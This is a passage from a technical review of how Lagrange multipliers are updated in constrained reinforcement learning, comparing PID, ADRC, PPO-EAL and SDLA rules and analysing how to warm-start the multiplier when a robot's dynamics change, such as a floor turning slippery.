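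The average has a drawback that this comparison doesn't address. If the cost stays exactly at the limit, Δ is zero, so the average and λ both decay to zero. λ can stay positive only if the agent stays over the limit. In the worked example with K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.1, the excess would settle permanently at about 4.8. Zhang and colleagues' agents also chose the action with the lowest predicted cost from several candidates, which may have kept costs down with little contribution from λ.

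Unlike the equation, the printed algorithm adds w times the positive part of Δ − I, so the stored value can rise but never fall. A single bad period after a shift would leave a permanent addition to λ, even if the old floor came back. Someone reimplementing the method has to choose between the two versions, which would behave differently after a shift.

### Gains depend on the scale of rewards and costs

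A gain is an amount of λ per unit of cost, and λ is an amount of reward per unit of cost, so gains can't be copied between tasks. For the slippery robot, λ needs to increase by only 0.4 for an excess of 20. With K_P = 1, as in the worked example and in Stooke and colleagues' sweeps, the first bad batch would raise λ by 20, which is fifty times too much. Their training settings also list a cost scaling of 1/10, which is easy to miss when reusing their gains.

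Every gain also has to scale with the rewards, as the required multiplier does. Stooke and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths:

β = ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

With β, reward and cost have equal influence on the policy update at λ = 1, whatever their units. To test this, three agents were trained in PointGoal1 with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, using K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.001. Their costs, returns and multipliers were nearly identical with β, but they learned in very different ways without it. A version based on each objective's effect on the action probabilities also worked, but its results were less uniform.

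This normalisation has not been tested on a dynamics shift, but it might also help there because β changes as soon as the gradients do. In the one-parameter model, the two gradients always oppose each other, so at λ = 1 they cancel exactly, whether the floor is dry or slippery. The required multiplier stays at 1, so the net excess after a shift is zero. But the cancellation also removes the damping from the reward's curvature. Under integral control alone, cost would swing around the limit indefinitely, so the proportional term becomes essential. In a real network, however, the gradients only partly oppose each other, and after a shift β depends on outdated critics.

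### Tuning the gains, and signs of trouble

Stooke and colleagues tuned their gains by hand. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, recommend starting with a proportional gain large enough to have a visible effect, then trying a range of integral gains around a step size that works for the ordinary update. The one-parameter model suggests the same order and gives rough starting values:

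1. Fix the units first, by normalising rewards and costs or using β, and choose the window over which the agent averages its costs.
2. Raise λ slightly in a settled agent and measure G, the eventual fall in cost, and T, the number of updates that 63% of the fall takes.
3. Set K_P near 1/G, so that a jump in cost raises λ by about the amount needed to cancel it.
4. Set K_I near K_P/T, then try values on either side.
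5. Add as little smoothing as the noise allows, and leave K_D at zero unless costs are likely to rise gradually.

For the slippery robot, G is 50 and T is 10, which gives K_P = 0.02 and K_I = 0.002. The excess decays smoothly and totals 200 cost-unit updates. The first burst under the ordinary update with K_I = 0.01 totals about half that, 99, but cost then dips almost 10 units below the limit. Raising the gains to K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01 cuts the total to 40, still without a dip. But if the cost measurements arrive two updates late, these higher gains make cost swing around the limit before it settles. In general, K_P × G/T × delay should stay well below 1.

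Sohrabi and colleagues' experiments show both the benefit of K_P and the harm of setting it too high. They trained an image classifier under a rule that each layer keep at most 30% of its connections. The ordinary update overshot in every layer, by 5 to 28 percentage points. PI control with the same integral gain kept every layer between 1.7 points below the target and 0.1 above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. In a related experiment, overshoot shrank steadily as they raised K_P, until the network no longer met the constraint. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent sign that K_P is too high would be a cost that levels off above the limit, and the first thing to try would be a larger K_I.

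Noise makes λ jump from update to update even when the true cost is steady. In a classification task with fairness constraints, Sohrabi and colleagues found that larger proportional gains made the multipliers noisier and destabilized training until the researchers smoothed the signal. With a smoothing weight of 0.99, PI control reduced the worst violation faster than the ordinary update. They did not test reinforcement learning, where measurements are usually noisier.

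Sohrabi and colleagues prove that ordinary momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, is equivalent to PI control with a negative proportional gain. It therefore raises λ more strongly while violations are shrinking and more weakly while they are growing. In the one-parameter model, a negative K_P reduces damping. Adam contains this kind of momentum. When used to update the multipliers in a simple classification problem where the correct values could be computed, Adam failed to converge to them, while PI control succeeded.

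If the multiplier stays high long after cost has fallen below the limit, the integral sum has probably grown too large, and the rule from *BCPPO* or a smaller K_I may fix it. When the gains are far too small, λ barely moves, as in the run by Spoor and colleagues in which the PI agent never reached its limit on Goal1.

*CSPO* (2026) describes the extra settings as a drawback of the PID method, and this drawback seems to grow with the number of constraints. *LOCU* (2026) tried gains similar to those of Stooke and colleagues on a task with several limits, and only a narrow range around K_I = 0.001 tracked the limits with reasonable stability. Each multiplier changes the policy that all the others help control, so a robot with separate limits on collisions, speed and motor torque could need its gains tuned together.

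## Update rules that estimate disturbances or act before costs rise

A PID rule responds only to costs that the agent has already measured, and an engineer has to choose its gains. Some recent methods try to estimate whatever is raising cost and cancel it. Others begin applying the penalty while cost is still under the limit.

### Estimating the push on cost

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which Han introduced in 1998, works without a model of what disturbs a system. The controller infers the total disturbance from how the system moves, then cancels it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* applies this idea to the multiplier. It treats cost, x, like a weight that forces push up or down:

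x'' = f − λ

Here λ pushes cost down, and f is everything else that affects cost, including the policy's pursuit of reward, sampling noise and, in principle, a change in friction. (The paper's main text adds λ, but its stability appendix subtracts it, which matches how a penalty works.) When cost is steady, x'' is zero and f equals λ, so if cost is steady at the limit, f is the required multiplier. For the slippery robot, f would rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

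The agent can't measure f directly, so an observer estimates it from λ and the rate at which cost is changing:

ξ' = −ωξ − ω²x' + ωλ

f̂ = ξ + ωx'

Here ξ is the observer's internal state, f̂ is its estimate of f, and ω is its gain. Differentiating f̂ and substituting the equation for x'' gives f̂' = ω(f − f̂), so each update closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between f̂ and f. With ω = 0.1, the estimate covers about 63% of a jump in f in ten updates. A larger ω makes the estimate respond faster but also amplifies noise, because the observer multiplies the difference between noisy batch costs by ω.

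The multiplier then combines this estimate with two feedback terms:

λ = k₁(x − r) + k₂(x' − r') + f̂ − r''

The reference path r is the cost that the controller is aiming for at that moment. Writing f̂ out in full turns this into a PID rule on the gap x − r, apart from the r'' term. Its gains are K_P = k₁ + ωk₂, K_I = ωk₁ and K_D = k₂ + ω. With ω fixed and r held at the limit, the method is simply a PID controller. The observer therefore has no earlier warning of a violation than PID has, since both see only measured costs. The new parts are the reference path and a procedure for choosing ω. (The paper's printed algorithm has K_D = k₁ + ω, which doesn't match its derivation, so anyone reimplementing it should check this line.)

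The procedure sets a lower bound on ω based on how strongly the disturbance depends on cost and on the cost's rate of change. The agent estimates these sensitivities during training. One estimate divides the change in the cost's acceleration by the change in cost and keeps the largest ratio seen so far. An abrupt jump could badly distort this estimate. Suppose batch costs run 25, 25, 45, 44. The last step gives a ratio of 41, and with the default gains of k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.01, the bound on ω rises above 4,000. Two nearly equal consecutive costs in a noisy run can have the same effect. An implementation would need a cap on ω or a minimum for the denominator.

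### The phase-lag theorem and its assumptions

The paper's main theoretical claim is a theorem about disturbances that rise and fall in a regular cycle. According to the theorem, f̂ has a smaller error at every frequency than an estimate based on the integral term alone. If ω is large enough, f̂ also has less phase lag, meaning it trails the disturbance by a smaller part of the cycle. The integral term is K_I times the running sum of x − r, so the comparison seems to favour ADRC over the ordinary update.

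But both estimates come from the same training loop, which ADRC controls, so the theorem shows only that the observer's estimate is better than the running sum inside that loop. An ADRC agent may not lag less than a separate agent that uses the ordinary update.

The proof of the lag claim also has a small error. The angle it uses for ADRC is described as the phase of the estimate's error but is actually the lag of the estimate. The conclusion still holds if one compares the two estimates directly, because the integral term always lags behind f̂. At the default gains, though, this extra lag is only about 0.7° for a disturbance that repeats every 60 updates.

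A more basic reason to doubt the second-order model is that it predicts more violations than many of the ADRC agents had. Once the observer has cancelled f, the gap x − r should behave like a spring with stiffness k₁ and drag k₂. At the default gains, it would oscillate about once every 20 updates and take about 139 updates to lose half its amplitude. An agent that oscillated around its limit like this would exceed it about half the time, and many of the ADRC agents did much better. Real policies probably respond differently. In the one-parameter model, for example, λ affects how fast cost changes rather than its acceleration. I would treat the second-order equation as motivation for the update rule, not as a description of a deep agent.

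A dynamics shift also fits the theory poorly. The stability result assumes that f changes no faster than some rate L, and bounds the eventual tracking error by a multiple of L/ω. When the floor suddenly turns slippery, f jumps, so no finite L covers that moment. The estimate still starts closing the new gap immediately, and the bound can apply again from there with a larger initial error. However, the cost of the unchanged policy also jumps from 25 to 45, and in the model cost can't jump.

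The paper justifies a finite L by arguing that if each update changes the action probabilities only slightly, expected cost can't change much either. This argument requires constant dynamics, and even then the resulting bound is too loose to give an engineer a useful value for L. With the paper's KL target of 0.02 and a common discount factor of 0.99, the bound allows cost to change in one update by 40 times the largest cost possible.

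### Lowering the target gradually

The reference path r starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. If the initial excess is e₀ and cost is steady at the start, the path is

r = d + e₀(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

where c sets the speed. With c = 0.1, and time measured in updates, the permitted excess halves after about 17 updates and falls to a tenth after about 39. The aim is to avoid a huge λ early in training, when the policy is far from safe and a sudden penalty could cause overshoot.

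The path permits violations by design, and the permitted excess, summed over updates, is 2e₀/c. Restarting the path when the slippery robot's cost jumped to 45 would permit an excess of 400 cost-unit updates, or 8,000 extra time steps of contact with hazards at 20 episodes per update. The robot's net excess under the ordinary rule with K_I = 0.01 was only 40. The controller also reduces λ when the cost is below the path, even if the cost is still above the limit.

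Planned violations do no damage in a simulator and may help the agent learn, but after deployment they are hard to justify unless the harm is mild, such as wasted energy. The published algorithm does not restart the path after a shift in dynamics, so by the middle of a long run r has reached the limit and no longer matters. The paper's analysis also allows the path to end slightly below the limit, which seems more useful on a real robot because it leaves some margin before the first bad batch.

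### Results for ADRC

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* tests the rule on three simulated robots (Car, Racecar and Ant) and four kinds of task, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. It combines each multiplier rule with PPO, TRPO (an older relative of PPO), and two algorithms that learn from stored experience, DDPG and TD3. The table gives the percentage of training episodes that exceeded the cost limit in some contrasting cases.

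| Task and algorithm | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 80.87 ± 19.17 | 72.30 ± 24.96 | 47.08 ± 21.58 |
| CarCircle, TRPO | 40.04 ± 1.30 | 40.67 ± 3.51 | 17.71 ± 2.92 |
| RacecarGoal, DDPG | 71.44 ± 9.47 | 72.05 ± 4.09 | 68.41 ± 5.77 |
| CarButton, TD3 | 99.97 ± 0.04 | 99.03 ± 1.00 | 99.04 ± 0.73 |
| RacecarButton, DDPG | 75.88 ± 4.41 | 88.26 ± 2.48 | 85.18 ± 6.77 |

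The improvement on CarCircle is clear. On RacecarGoal with PPO, the 25-point gap between PID and ADRC is large but uncertain. If the spreads are standard deviations across seeds, a 95% interval for the gap runs from about −9 to 59 points. DDPG and TD3 gained little on several tasks, and both had the fewest violations on RacecarButton with the ordinary update. Outdated experience or poor critics may have limited these agents more than the multiplier did.

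Some of the improvement comes from extra caution. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, TRPO with PID had an average training cost of 24.41 and broke the limit in 39.33% of episodes. ADRC cut these to 12.02 and 0.93%, but average reward fell from 1,448 to 1,081. The algorithm's derivative term may contribute, because it counts only rises in cost, which turns noise into an extra penalty. A PID agent with a lower limit would be a useful comparison.

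The choice of gains still matters. On CarPush with PPO, the violation rate was 16.25% with k₁ = 0.1 but 86.08% with k₁ = 1, which is worse than PID's 67.28%.

An ablation removed the reference path and the adaptive ω in turn. For TRPO on CarButton, violations rose from 26.35% to 74.95% without the path and to 71.85% with ω fixed, while PID had 85.15%. For PPO on RacecarGoal, violations in this set of runs were 33.08% for the full method and 79.25% for PID. The two reduced versions had 54.08% and 65.40%, but the paper's tables label them inconsistently. An agent that meets a slippery floor late in training has effectively lost its reference path, so the version without the path is probably the better guide to performance after a shift.

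No experiment in the paper changed the dynamics during learning. The closest test of a disturbance added noise to the training of a simulated swimmer. At the highest noise level, ADRC's violation rate rose from 11.30% to 23.95% and its reward fell from 35.66 to 12.41. The PID agent in the comparison had no added noise.

### Responding to a rise in cost

A rising cost can serve as a warning while it is still below the limit. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, use this idea together with the squared penalty of an augmented Lagrangian:

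J − λ(J_C − d) − (β/2)[J_C − d]₊²

The bracket with a plus sign is zero below the limit. Above it, the policy gradient weights cost by λ + β(J_C − d). A 20-unit jump in cost above the limit would therefore add 20β to that weight before λ changed. The squared penalty thus has the same immediate effect as a proportional term, but only after a violation.

The practical algorithm appears to lose this benefit. Inside the square, it replaces the excess cost with PPO's estimate of how much the new policy changes cost, computed from normalised advantages. That estimate is about zero at the start of each policy update, whether the agent is 2 units over the limit or 200. As printed, the penalty discourages the policy from raising cost further, but it does not respond to the size of the violation. Ding and colleagues also set β equal to the multiplier's small learning rate. When they made it 50 or 100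 times larger, the trained walking robot no longer met all its limits.

The second change is to the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d) + k(J_C − previous J_C))

Here α is the ordinary step size. The last term, which Ding and colleagues call momentum, is effectively a proportional term unless λ hits zero. Each increment it adds stays in λ, so over time the increments add up to k times the total change in cost. The proportional effect explains why the term would damp oscillations.

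Like PID's derivative term, it can raise λ before a gradual rise in cost reaches the limit, but not before an abrupt jump. Even for a gradual rise, k has to be large enough to outweigh the ordinary part of the update. At a cost of 15 and with α = 0.01, the ordinary part lowers λ by 0.1, so if cost is rising by 0.5 per update, λ rises only if k is more than 0.2.

Ding and colleagues tested the term on a simulated four-legged robot with limits on joint position, speed and torque. Across five seeds, it halved the average rate of torque violations from 0.0084% to 0.0042%, which is below the limit of 0.005%. Only two of the five policies trained with the term clearly met all three limits, compared with one without it. In their main comparisons, the ordinary Lagrangian method also met the limits on every benchmark, though often with less reward.

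They then deployed the policies on a real robot arm that fits a gear onto a shaft. In successful trials, the average peak contact force was 53.4 newtons with plain PPO, 28.7 with PPO-EAL and 21.5 with the extra term. When they varied the shaft's position and the gear's mass, PPO-EAL succeeded in about 80% of 20 trials and plain PPO in none. Although a heavier gear changes the dynamics, the policies had stopped learning by then, so no multiplier was in use. The comparison therefore supports training with a cost limit, which plain PPO lacked, but doesn't show whether a faster multiplier helps.

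### Starting the penalty below the limit

A barrier is an older way to act before a violation. Adding κ log(d − J_C) to the objective weights cost by κ/(d − J_C), so with κ = 1 the weight is 0.1 at 10 units below the limit and 1 at one unit below. Ding and colleagues point out that barriers bias the objective and often lead to worse policies. A log barrier also needs a separate rule for recovery after a sudden jump, because the logarithm is undefined above the limit. Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization, a method presented at AAAI, similarly applies a penalty before the policy crosses its limit. Such a penalty keeps the agent further from the limit but does not predict changes in friction.

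Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do without the running sum altogether. Their method, SDLA, calculates λ afresh from each batch of episodes. If R and C are an episode's reward and cost, and c is the batch's mean cost, it chooses the λ between 0 and a cap that minimises

τ log(mean of e^((R − λC)/τ)) + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

Below the cap, a positive solution satisfies

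λ = β(c + m − d)

where m is a weighted average of the episodes' costs. The weights grow exponentially with R − λC, so m depends mostly on the episodes with the best penalised return. With the default τ = 1, an episode that scores 10 points higher gets about 22,000 times the weight.

This gives λ some information that the mean cost lacks. If a few episodes earn unusually high rewards by cutting through hazards, the policy is likely to move towards that behaviour. Those episodes raise m, and therefore λ, before the average cost has risen much. However, this warns only of changes in the policy, not of changes to the floor.

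When all episodes have the same cost, m equals c and the rule becomes λ = β(2c − d). With the default β = 0.1 and a limit of 25, the penalty starts at a cost of 12.5, and λ is 2.5 at the limit. After the slippery robot's cost jumps to 45, λ is 6.5, regardless of how long the robot had been safe, because the rule keeps no running sum. λ still lags by one update, since each policy update uses the λ from the previous batch.

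The drawback is that cost may not settle at the limit. For the slippery robot, where G = 50, this simplified rule would give a settled cost of about 15.9 on the dry floor and 17.7 on the slippery one. Both are safe but lose some reward. If G were 1 and the required multiplier rose from 5 to 15, the settled cost would rise from about 27 to 35, and the violation would never end. Yu and colleagues prove that SDLA finds the exact optimum when β matches the required multiplier in a particular way. A shift that changes the required multiplier would generally break that match.

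The quick response can also cause oscillation. In the constant-cost case, SDLA acts like proportional control with K_P = 2β = 0.2. For the slippery robot, this makes K_P × G/T × delay about 1, but it should be well below 1. A smaller β would reduce the oscillation but also weaken the penalty.

Yu and colleagues compared SDLA with PPO-Lagrangian on simulated walking robots with a cost limit of 25. On Ant, 38.7% of PPO-Lagrangian's updates were over the limit, compared with 6.7% of SDLA's. On Walker2d, the shares were 41.7% and 13.0%. SDLA also cut the average excess, counting updates below the limit as zero, by 94.4% on Ant and 71.3% on Walker2d. λ moved about ten times as much per update under SDLA, so large changes in the multiplier do not necessarily indicate poor control.

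An ablation helps separate the effect of acting early from that of the rest of the method. A version that measured weighted cost against the full limit exceeded the limit in 52.9% of updates on Ant. Starting the penalty at half the limit, with a steeper response, reduced this to 24.8%, and the full SDLA method reduced it to 6.7%. On Swimmer, the figures were 77.9%, 74.1% and 27.1%. Without the rest of the method, the earlier, steeper penalty helped a lot on Ant but hardly at all on Swimmer. The full method also had a lower average cost than either alternative, so again some of the safety may come from a wider margin. These experiments did not change the dynamics during training.

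### Warnings from outside the cost signal

All of these rules use the agent's rewards and costs to detect danger. In an experiment with simulated cars, Tetteh and Fleming instead used a vision-language model, which relates images to text. In principle, such a model could recognise a wet road before the car skids on it. They found safety gains, but no evidence that the agents anticipated danger, and the effect through the multiplier was negligible.

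The way λ was updated probably explains much of this. Because Adam was used to update λ, a signal that made every excess 10% larger would leave λ's steps almost unchanged. The signal would have to change the sign or timing of the excess to have much effect, and the gap between cost and limit was usually too wide for a small adjustment to do that. λ was also updated so infrequently that even a correct warning could come long before the next update.

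None of their runs changed the dynamics midway, so the experiment doesn't show whether an outside signal could help with a sudden shift. A sensor for wheel slip or road temperature might detect ice before the first high-cost episode ends. To benefit, the agent would have to use the reading to change λ immediately, instead of blending it into the next average cost.

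## Choosing the multiplier's starting value when the dynamics change

When a sensor detects ice, or an operator announces that the robot is moving to a wet yard, an engineer can overwrite λ instead of waiting for it to climb. The obvious options are to keep the old value, reset λ to zero, raise it to a cautious value, or warm-start it with an estimate of the multiplier that the new dynamics require.

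Under the ordinary update, the choice fixes the net excess that follows:

net excess = (required λ − starting λ) / K_I

This is the earlier identity counted from the shift, and it holds under the same conditions. At K_I = 0.01, each unit of error in the starting value adds 100 cost-unit updates, or 2,000 extra time steps in contact with hazards if the robot drives 20 episodes per update.

### Four starting values compared

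In the worked example, cost jumps 10 units over the limit and the required multiplier rises by 10. Suppose it rises from 5 to 15. The one-parameter model, with K_I = 0.01, gives these results:

| Choice | Starting λ | Net excess | Gross violation | Unused cost allowance | Updates until cost stays within 1 unit of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to zero | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | none | about 256 |
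| Keep the old value | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none | about 216 |
| Estimate that is 2 too low | 13 | 200 | 200 | none | about 39 |
| Exact estimate | 15 | 0 | about 83 | about 83 | about 19 |
| Cautious value | 20 | −500 | about 44 | about 544 | about 184 |

Even an imperfect estimate of the required multiplier prevents most of the violation. Supplying 8 of the 10 missing units cuts total violation from 1,000 to 200, and cost never dips below the limit. The engineer can supply up to about 8.9 units without causing a dip, because the policy takes time to respond and the unavoidable violation in the meantime adds the last 1.1 units to λ. A starting value slightly below the required one is therefore a good target for avoiding both a long burst of violations and a period of over-caution.

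The cautious value adds 15 units to λ, 5 more than necessary. This roughly halves the gross violation compared with the exact starting value, but cost then falls about 4.5 units below the limit and takes almost as long to return as it would with the old λ. At a required multiplier of 15, the agent forgoes at least 15 units of reward for each unit of allowance it leaves unused, so the 544 unused units amount to more than 8,000 units of lost reward, summed over updates. Doubling the extra λ from 15 to 30 would reduce gross violation only from 44 to about 19 and leave about 2,019 units unused. That may be justified if a violation injures someone, but not if it wastes a little electricity.

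Resetting λ to zero is the worst choice here. Without the penalty, the policy takes more risk, so cost climbs from 10 units over the limit to about 13 before it starts to fall. A reset makes sense when λ is far too high, for example after a long period when no policy could meet the limit, or when the new conditions remove the incentive to take risks.

How much a warm start helps depends on K_I. With K_I = 0.01, an exact start reduces gross violation from 1,000 to 83. With K_I = 0.1, the reduction is only from 136 to 65, because the faster multiplier would soon have caught up anyway. The slippery robot benefits even less. Its gain of 0.01 is twenty times the threshold for oscillation, and starting λ at 0.9 instead of 0.5 only lowers its gross violation from about 155 to about 128 and makes the subsequent dip slightly deeper. An engineer with an oscillating agent should correct the gains before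 adjusting the starting value.

If a shift is announced, the engineer can also warm-start the multiplier before it happens. A warm start at the moment of the shift can't prevent the first jump in cost, but an earlier one can reduce the resulting violation. Suppose that, ten updates before the floor changes, the engineer raises λ by 10 and holds it there. Cost on the dry floor falls to 6.3 units below the limit, so the jump takes it only 3.7 units above. The violation then totals about 37 instead of 100, but about 37 units of allowance go unused before the shift.

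### Estimating the required multiplier

With a simulator, the engineer can produce a λ-profile for each condition the robot might meet and read off the λ at which cost crosses the limit. In Spoor and colleagues' sweep, neighbouring values are about 3 units apart near λ = 15, so the nearest grid point could be 1.5 units from the crossing, equivalent to 150 cost-unit updates. Interpolating between two grid points would usually be more accurate than using the nearest one.

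The agent can choose a starting value without a simulator by keeping a table of past conditions. Whenever it has settled, it records the current conditions, such as estimated friction or payload, along with the average λ over many updates. It stores an average because the latest value of an oscillating λ could be far from the centre of the oscillation. When familiar conditions return, the agent looks up the stored average and uses it as the starting value.

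Entries in the table can go out of date even if the floor doesn't change. The required λ depends on the learned policy as well as the dynamics, so a robot that has since learned a safer route may need a lower value. It also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the training code divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, the same floor will need a different λ after the estimate changes, so the table should store the scale next to each entry.

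If the robot has met several wet floors, the engineer has to choose one starting value from a range of past values. Starting too low causes violations, and starting too high leaves allowance unused. Each unit of error in the starting value adds 1/K_I units of violation or unused allowance. If a unit of violation is four times as bad as a unit of unused allowance, the best starting value, ignoring policy lag, is the 80th percentile of the past values. If the two are equally bad, it is the median.

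When there are no records, the ceiling derived earlier from a safe policy's reward and its margin below the limit can provide a cautious starting value. For the slippery robot, that ceiling was 1.2. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) uses a cruder ceiling of H/γ for changing CMDPs, where H is the episode length, rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and γ is the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint. With 1,000 steps and a margin of 10, this gives 100. The bound is valid, but starting the multiplier there would leave the robot with a net shortfall of almost 10,000 cost-unit updates.

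### Learned starting values

Meta-learning seems a natural way to learn a starting multiplier, because it trains an agent on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to the next one. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known theoretical framework for constrained problems. The framework learns an initial policy and a learning rate for each new task, but not a starting multiplier, because the algorithm it uses within a task, CRPO, has no multiplier. CRPO improves reward while the constraints hold and otherwise takes a step to reduce one of the violated costs.

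Their starting point is a bound for a single task. After M steps at learning rate α, both the lost reward and the constraint violation are at most

(2/(αM)) × KL(optimal policy, initial policy) + a term proportional to α

The KL divergence here is an average over the states that the optimal policy visits. After each task, the meta-learner adjusts the initial policy and the learning rate to reduce this bound on the tasks so far. The optimal policy is not available, so the meta-learner uses the policy that CRPO returned instead, and Khattar and colleagues bound the error this introduces.

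Over T tasks, the average violation is then at most of the order of

(1/√M) × √(1/√T + E/T + D²)

where E is the accumulated estimation error and D² measures how far the tasks' learned policies lie from the best single starting policy. More tasks shrink the first term but not D², so experience with ice helps less on a task that calls for an entirely different policy.

This result doesn't bound a burst, because it concerns the policy that CRPO returns at the end of each task, and a burst happens while the agent is still adapting. The result also averages signed violations, so a task that finishes well under its limit offsets one that finishes over it.

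Khattar and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, and on three simulated bodies, Acrobot, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid. They drew tasks with different rewards and dynamics and compared their learned starting policy with random policies, averages of earlier policies, and a policy trained on one other task. On Frozen Lake with dissimilar tasks, the learned starting policy reached higher reward and lower constraint violation sooner than the alternatives. On Acrobot, the policy trained on another task earned high reward but did not satisfy both constraints. This suggests that keeping an old policy after a shift may lead to violations, although these experiments started a new training run for each task and did not change the dynamics during training.

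Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, also learn initial policy weights. They adapt to each task with several CPO steps and differentiate through those steps to improve the initial weights. CPO has no slowly changing λ, so here too the learned weights address policy lag. They note that a primal-dual method, which has a multiplier, could replace CPO.

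*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound that includes the squared distance between the multiplier's starting value and a comparison value, divided by twice the multiplier's step size. The paper's algorithm starts the multiplier at zero, but starting near the required value would shrink this term, so a learned starting value could be chosen to minimise the squared distance. Across many past tasks, the single starting value with the smallest average squared distance to the required multipliers is their mean. A meta-learner could therefore begin with a running mean of those multipliers, then make the starting value depend on measured friction or mass.

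*Provably Data-driven Lagrangian Relaxation for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies planning problems that recur with small variations, such as routing the same delivery network under each day's demand. A Lagrangian method moves the constraints that link the vehicles into the objective, then searches for good multipliers. Past problems can supply either the final multipliers or a starting point for that search.

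With N past problems and s linking constraints, the error in learning final multipliers is proportional to s/√N, and the error in learning a warm start is proportional to s/N. Quadrupling the number of past problems would halve the first error and quarter the second. Le and colleagues prove that no method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor.

The analogy with reinforcement learning is loose. For a given planning problem, the quality of the multipliers is a concave function that a solver can evaluate without causing harm during the search. A reinforcement learning agent observes only noisy costs, from a policy that is still adapting. The theory also assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the old ones, so these rates aren't guaranteed when a robot that has only operated on damp floors first encounters ice. Still, the result supports using past multipliers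 to set λ's starting value and then continuing to update it, rather than fixing λ at a predicted value.

### What else to reset

Overwriting λ alone may have no lasting effect. Stooke and colleagues' PID rule recomputes λ from its three terms at every update, so the engineer has to change the accumulated sum I. For the slippery robot, with K_I = 0.01 and a required multiplier of 0.9, I should be 90. If the engineer sets λ to 0.9 but leaves I at 50, the next update overwrites the new λ.

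The proportional term adds to the warm start. In the worked example with K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.1, PI control without a warm start had a gross violation of 100 and no dip. Raising I enough to supply the missing 10 units reduces the gross violation to about 37, with a dip of about 1.4 units. For a short time, λ is 10 units higher than it needs to be, which speeds up the policy's response. If the engineer's value for I is already cautious, the extra 10 units could take cost well below the limit.

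The derivative term responds to increases in cost, so it also needs a starting value for the previous cost. Restarting the whole controller on the slippery floor would set the previous cost to zero, and the derivative term would respond to the full cost of 45 as a sudden rise. Keeping the last dry-floor cost of 25 gives the actual rise of 20, but the warm start already accounts for that rise, so the controller would respond to it twice. Setting the previous cost to the first measurement on the slippery floor prevents this.

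Adam's running averages still include gradients from the old floor, which can lower the new λ for several updates or raise it in oversized steps. Resetting both averages and Adam's step counter to zero avoids these effects. If only the averages are reset, Adam does not correct for their starting at zero, and the first step is about 3.2 learning rates instead of one.

Even a fresh Adam optimiser will push λ past a starting value that is exactly right. Adam keeps taking full-sized steps while the policy is still bringing cost down, and 12 of them would repeat the entire change in λ that the slippery robot required. Holding λ fixed for roughly the policy's response time would prevent this, but a wrong estimate would go uncorrected for that long.

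The cost average needs clearing too. Dry-floor episodes left in the window make the violation look smaller at first. Later, the worst early episodes on the slippery floor keep the average high after the policy has improved, which pushes λ up unnecessarily. Clearing the window removes both errors but makes the first few averages noisier.

Whether to reset the policy and critics is a separate decision. However, if the agent has a single critic trained on r − λc, warm-starting the multiplier at a large value can temporarily damage the policy updates. These recommendations follow from the update rules rather than from experiments on resets.

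### What theory guarantees when the dynamics change

Some theoretical work on CMDPs that change over time uses algorithms that restart parts of the agent on a schedule. The amount of change is measured by a variation budget, the sum of the changes in rewards, costs and transition probabilities between consecutive episodes. An abrupt jump adds to this sum only once, however long its effects last, and a floor that changes a little in every episode can gradually reach the same total.

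Ding and Lavaei assume that the agent knows its budget, or an upper bound on it, in advance. Their constraint sets a minimum on a useful quantity instead of a maximum on a harmful one, but the multiplier works the same way. With a finite set of states and a known safety margin, both the lost reward and the cumulative violation grow at most in proportion to M^(2/3) times the cube root of the budget, where M is now the number of episodes. The average violation per episode therefore tends to zero, but slowly, since a run a thousand times longer lowers the bound on the average by a factor of ten.

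Wei and colleagues give two algorithms for finite sets of states. One knows the budget, while the other tries out several guesses and learns which works best. The restarts treat the multiplier differently:

| Restart | What it resets | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, policy restart | Policy to random actions, value estimates to zero | Multiplier |
| Ding and Lavaei, evaluation restart | Data window used to estimate values | Policy and multiplier |
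| Wei and colleagues, known budget | Visit counts to zero, reward and safety estimates to their maximum | Multiplier, after one update |
| Wei and colleagues, unknown budget | The whole inner algorithm, including the multiplier to zero | Learned preferences among budget guesses |

Ding and Lavaei set the multiplier to zero only at the beginning of the run. Each later restart resets the policy but keeps the multiplier's current value. On a physical robot, resetting the policy could itself cause a burst of constraint violations, because a robot choosing random actions among hazards will hit some of them.

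The restarts also follow a fixed schedule. Ding and Lavaei's settings for this case restart the policy every 2,500 episodes in a run of a million episodes with a combined budget of 8. If the floor changes just after a restart, the next one is almost 2,500 episodes away. Until then, the policy and multiplier continue to update, but the value estimate used to update the multiplier may still include data from before the change. Ding and Lavaei leave it to future work to trigger restarts when a change is detected.

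Multiplier lag is easier to see in the algorithm by Wei and colleagues. Its multiplier is a virtual queue (a running total of the safety shortfall) divided by a constant. The queue changes only at the end of a frame, which lasts about 1,000 episodes with the same run length and budget. If the dynamics change abruptly early in a frame, the agent keeps the old multiplier for nearly all of those episodes. Each new frame also starts with every action's safety estimate at its maximum, which encourages exploration but gives no protection against unfamiliar hazards.

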